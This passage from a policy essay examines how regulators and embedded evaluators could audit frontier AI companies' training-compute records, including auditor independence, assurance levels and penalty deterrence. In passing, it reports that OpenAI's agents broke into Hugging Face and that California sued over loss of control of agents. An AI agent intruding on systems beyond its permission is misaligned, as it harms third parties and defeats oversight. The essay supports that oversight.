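Suppose Company A reserves a tenth of its approved compute for adapting the model for a defense ministry. On 3 March, the regulator commits to every field of the record separately and logs the root. It then prepares three versions:

| Field | Public | Regulator | Inspector on site |
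|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Approved on 3 March under rule version 1, with the reason | The same, with all the evidence | Approved on 3 March |
| Amount | Between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP | Requested 2.6 × 10^26, approved up to 3 × 10^26 | Up to 3 × 10^26 |
| Dates | Second and third quarters | 1 April to 30 September | Start and stop time of every job |
| Site | Country | Registration number | Building, hall and chip serial numbers |
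| Chip type | Released after a year | 48,000 H100s | 48,000 H100s |
| Model design | Withheld | Active parameters and training tokens | Code and weights, in the sealed room only |
| Customer | Company A and a government body | Company A and the ministry | Contract number and reserved hours |
| Purpose | General-purpose model | The same, with a version for the ministry | Approved software for each job |

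Each reader gets only the parts of the record they need. The regulator doesn't get the serial numbers, and the inspector doesn't get the safety plan, so a spy who recruited one person in either office would still not have all of it.

The public can check that the approval entered the log before the run began and that the run was large enough to need approval. A journalist can compare the approval with refusals under the same rule version. If the regulator refused Company D's request for an amount in the same band, the journalist can ask the regulator why it treated the two requests differently. A year later, anyone can check the chip type against the commitment from March.

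The regulator can check that the two estimates agree and that Company A's applications are consistent with one another. It can also compare Company A's evidence with Company D's. If some of the regulator's criteria are secret, a design like Bicakci's for grant decisions could let an appeal board confirm, without reading the criteria, that the regulator judged both companies by the same version. But the regulator can't tell from its files what the chips did, only what the company says it will do.

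The inspector can count the chips, match the jobs to the approval, and rerun a sample of the jobs in the sealed room. Cankaya thinks a verifier can learn too little about secret AI development from a total FLOP figure alone, so the inspector gets access to individual jobs. However, the inspector sees only one company and cannot judge whether the approval was fair.

Readers can't tell whether Company A stopped at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, because the published band extends to 10^27. The company could attach a zero-knowledge proof that its logged total stayed below the approved amount. Without one, readers have to trust the inspector.

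## Choosing auditors and acting on what they find

Readers have to trust the inspector, who may lack the skill to notice a false record or the right to publish what they find. Once an inspector reports a mismatch, someone has to decide whether the company lied and what it should pay.

### Four kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Access | Skill | Pay | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can demand records by law | Strong on rules, but competes with AI companies for engineers | Public money | Doesn't need the company's goodwill, but politicians can lean on it |
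| Accounting firm | Set by contract | Strong on invoices, inventories and ledgers, weak on replaying a training run | Usually the audited company | Can lose the client |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Whatever the company agrees to | Strong on models and training | Mostly donations | Has no fee to lose, but the company may not invite it back |
| International inspectorate | Set by treaty | Has to recruit from member states | Member states | Doesn't depend on companies, but powerful members can block it |

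The last kind doesn't yet exist for compute. Among the others, the most visible problem is who pays the auditor. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic is paying for the evaluation directly, though it thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or a government.

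Donations can replace the fee a company pays its auditor. The nonprofit METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But a nonprofit still needs the company to give it access, and the company has reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key to public models in one and probed its public systems in the other, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

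Even skilled auditors may not have time to review all the evidence themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they called significantly worse than a human researcher's. An auditor with a month of job logs from 100,000 chips would face the same problem.

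A regulator could combine these strengths for Company A. It would use its legal powers to get the records, have accountants reconcile the log with chip purchases and power bills, and have a nonprofit replay a sample of jobs. If the regulator chose both contractors and paid them from a levy on all large developers, Company A couldn't dismiss either one.

Auditors also need oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines the firms that audit American listed companies. The paper also recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. Several of its contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would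 gain work from such a system, but these rules would restrict them too.

### Four levels of assurance

The same paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels auditors rely more on what the company gives them and can mainly speak about one system. At the higher ones they take less for granted and look at the whole organization. The paper names compute allocation among the information auditors should see, in proportion to the level. Applied to Company A's compute records, the levels would work out roughly like this:

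| Level | Status in January 2026 | What the auditor could conclude about compute |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline | The declared total for one run follows from the figures the company supplied |
| AAL-2 | Near-term goal for the leading companies | The company's logs, invoices, internal reports and staff interviews agree with one another |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | Samples of the logs also agree with evidence the company didn't produce, such as network taps |
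| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | The company hasn't deceived the auditor in any way that matters, which includes hiding chips |

An AAL-1 audit would probably pass the understated Run 17. An AAL-2 audit might catch it, because the chip-hour records and the power bill would be 50% too high. It would miss the understatement if the company had also assigned the extra hours to an invented customer.

An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, an AAL-2 conclusion about Company A's compute split should lapse when the company opens a new data center.

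### METR inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

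Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. They were allowed to disclose this, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss.

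METR could also contradict Anthropic, its host. On the same day, Anthropic published METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced a separate, longer arrangement that gives a METR team "employee-like access". Six people have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material. By contrast, evaluators in Anthropic's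 lowest tier need its approval to publish.

Ten days earlier, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. The companies were also considering having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect trade secrets, but it would stop one auditor from comparing how two companies count their compute.

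### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors have narrower tasks:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
- **Transluce** has six weeks, starting in early December, to review the company's tests for deception and similar behavior.
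- **METR** is assessing alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Goodfire** analyzes models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish what it finds.

Their rights to publish come with unusual conditions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

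Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff, decides on its requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it will give the unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

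Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objects that an independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI choose which employees Apollo may interview or set different terms for each assessor. The criticism is fair. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that access would be comparable to an employee's, and Transluce says that its access isn't. But the assessors' right to report what OpenAI refuses them matters a lot, because a reader who knows that OpenAI withheld the training logs will read the conclusions differently.

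### Whether the assessors can see compute records

METR's report describes access to Anthropic's figures for training compute in each area of research (German version in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). Using these figures, METR said it was "confident" that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Anthropic treats compute as commercially sensitive information that it can't share with the public, so readers have to trust METR's conclusion.

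CNA lists customer data and model architecture as exclusions for METR's embedded team, but not compute records. METR can't estimate a run's FLOP from its architecture without the number of active parameters, so it has only the hardware estimate. Without customer data, it also can't check that hours logged as customer requests were really spent on them.

OpenAI's published list of what assessors may see covers saved models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and talks with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The list doesn't name compute records. METR may come across some while studying the large reinforcement learning run, but none of the four firms has the job of checking how OpenAI divides its compute.

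### Three dismissals

Auditors also depend on employees who can explain what a log entry means. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them link their dismissal to their contact with evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking its intellectual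 property. He denies leaking any. Wang said the reason she was given was that she had opened an executive's email, which she had once had access to for work.

OpenAI answered that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also released an internal memo that reads, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the evidence.

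An engineer at Company A who knows that a job is mislabeled may keep quiet if she isn't sure what she can safely tell an auditor. The audit contract should therefore name the subjects that staff may discuss, allow private interviews, and require the company to give written reasons if it later dismisses anyone the auditor interviewed. An outside arbiter could then read those reasons.

### The EU's AI Office

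A regulator with legal powers can audit a developer without being invited. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and require the developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the main duties or for giving false or misleading answers.

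The office can therefore demand the compute estimate behind a developer's declared total and punish a false one. But the Act's article on evaluations covers access to the model, for example through its source code, and doesn't mention entering a data center. The office would probably need Company A's cooperation to install a power meter.

The office also has a small staff, which the Commission put at more than 125 in 2025, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. METR's review of Anthropic addressed only one question and took about 27 person-weeks. Doing a review of that size at each of ten developers every quarter would take roughly 24 people working full-time, about a fifth of the 2025 staff.

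### After a mismatch

Suppose an auditor replays 500 GPU-hours from Company A's log and one result differs from the declared one. The auditor should log the mismatch before telling the company, so that neither of them can drop it quietly. After that, the rule could prescribe six steps:

1. **Repeat the check.** The auditor replays the same hour on a second machine. If the result now matches, the auditor's own equipment was at fault and the case closes.
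2. **Ask for more evidence.** Company A has five working days to hand over the saved weights, the software versions and the chip's error reports. If it logged the wrong software version, a replay with the right one will match.
3. **Widen the sample.** The auditor draws 3,000 more GPU-hours at random, enough for a 95 percent chance of finding a problem that affects 0.1 percent of the work, and also checks other jobs from the same team and the same chip.
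4. **Decide between fault and deceit.** A panel that neither side controls applies criteria written in advance.
5. **Publish.** The regulator publishes the finding, the company's reply and a list of anything it withheld.
6. **Impose the penalty.** The size follows from a published scale.

The fourth step is the hardest, but the expected error rate can help. At the highest expected rate of silent chip errors, one in 10,000 GPU-hours, 500 GPU-hours of honestly reported work would contain at least one error about 5 percent of the time, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of deceit. Three or more would occur by chance in about 2 of 100,000 audits. One broken chip could cause several errors, however, so the panel should check which chips and jobs they came from. Errors from a single chip suggest a fault. Errors that cluster in jobs with understated compute suggest deceit, particularly if the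 company has also lost the checkpoints.

Both sides should agree on these steps before the first audit, when neither knows whom they will favor. After a mismatch, Company A would have a strong incentive to ask for a fifth replay, and a hostile regulator would have a strong incentive to stop at one. Agreeing early also avoids delay. At 40 percent utilization, Company A's 100,000 chips do about 10^26 FLOP in a month, so the company could finish the disputed run during a month of arguing over procedure.

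Publication needs a deadline too. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but a false compute total contains nothing to patch, so the company needs only enough time to correct factual errors.

### When cheating pays

A company that weighs costs will obey a rule if

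chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a training run the rules forbid and expects to sell the model's services for $200 million. It would gain $100 million by cheating.

California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can pursue it. Even if detection were certain, the maximum penalty for one violation would be 1 percent of the company's gain. At a 50 percent chance of detection, the state would need to prove more than 200 violations, each at the maximum penalty, for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. In November California sued OpenAI over loss of control of its agents, and ITPro reports that the attorney general counts 80 incidents. If each incident drew the maximum penalty, the total would be $80 million, less than the cost of this run. Since SB 53 doesn't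 require developers to disclose compute totals, understating one might not even be a violation.

The EU's fine grows with the company. This table gives the yearly turnover at which a 3 percent fine would outweigh the $100 million gain, ignoring exchange rates:

| Chance of detection | Fine needed | Turnover needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $105 million | $3.5 billion |
| 50% | $200 million | $6.7 billion |
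| 30% | $333 million | $11 billion |
| 5% | $2 billion | $67 billion |

The largest developers' corporate parents meet the threshold in most of these rows. A start-up with a turnover of $1 billion meets none of them, because its maximum fine is $30 million.

A developer gains much less by breaking a rule that only requires paperwork. Suppose it saves $5 million by not notifying the Commission and not evaluating its model. The maximum fine is at least €15 million, and a 50 percent chance of paying that much is enough to deter the developer, provided the Commission imposes the full amount. California's $1 million fine is too small to deter it.

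Withdrawing the model changes the result more than raising the fine. If the Commission ordered the start-up's model off the market before its first sale, and all its customers were in the EU, being caught would cost $200 million in lost sales plus the $30 million fine. Cheating would then lose money on average if the chance of detection were above 43 percent. If the company had already made half its sales, the threshold would be 77 percent. So a quick decision deters more than a slow one, even with the same penalty. Withdrawal would do less against a company that wanted the model for its own research, since it could have used the model to build the next one before the order came.

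This arithmetic doesn't apply to states, because an inspectorate can't fine them. The penalty a state faces for being caught is how other states respond, for example by resuming their own forbidden runs.

### False alarms and excuses

An honest company may also pay a penalty if the regulator mistakes a fault for deceit. The test then becomes

(chance of punishing a cheat − chance of punishing an honest company) × cost > gain

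If a regulator punishes half of the cheats and no honest companies, it needs a $200 million fine to deter the forbidden run. If it also punishes 10 percent of honest companies, it needs $250 million, because honest companies now risk the fine too. If it punishes no honest companies, but half of the cheats it would have punished escape by blaming a hardware fault, the chance of punishing a cheat falls to 25 percent and the fine has to be $400 million. With both problems the fine has to be $667 million, which the EU's rule allows only for a company with a turnover of at least $22 billion.

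False alarms also wear down the people who handle them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 monthly reports are false, and a check catches 95 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. It raises about 59 alarms, about 50 of them about honest companies. Officials who see this every month will start accepting excuses without looking, which helps the companies that cheat. A second, independent check with the same error rates, applied to each flagged report, would leave about 9 correct alarms and 2 or 3 false ones.

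A second check helps only if the errors are random. If the regulator's software rounds numbers incorrectly, it will flag the same honest company every time, so the company should be able to have the replay done on equipment it trusts. The regulator should also publish how many alarms it raised each year, how many it attributed to hardware faults, and on what evidence. Outsiders can then ask why if one company accounts for most of the faults.
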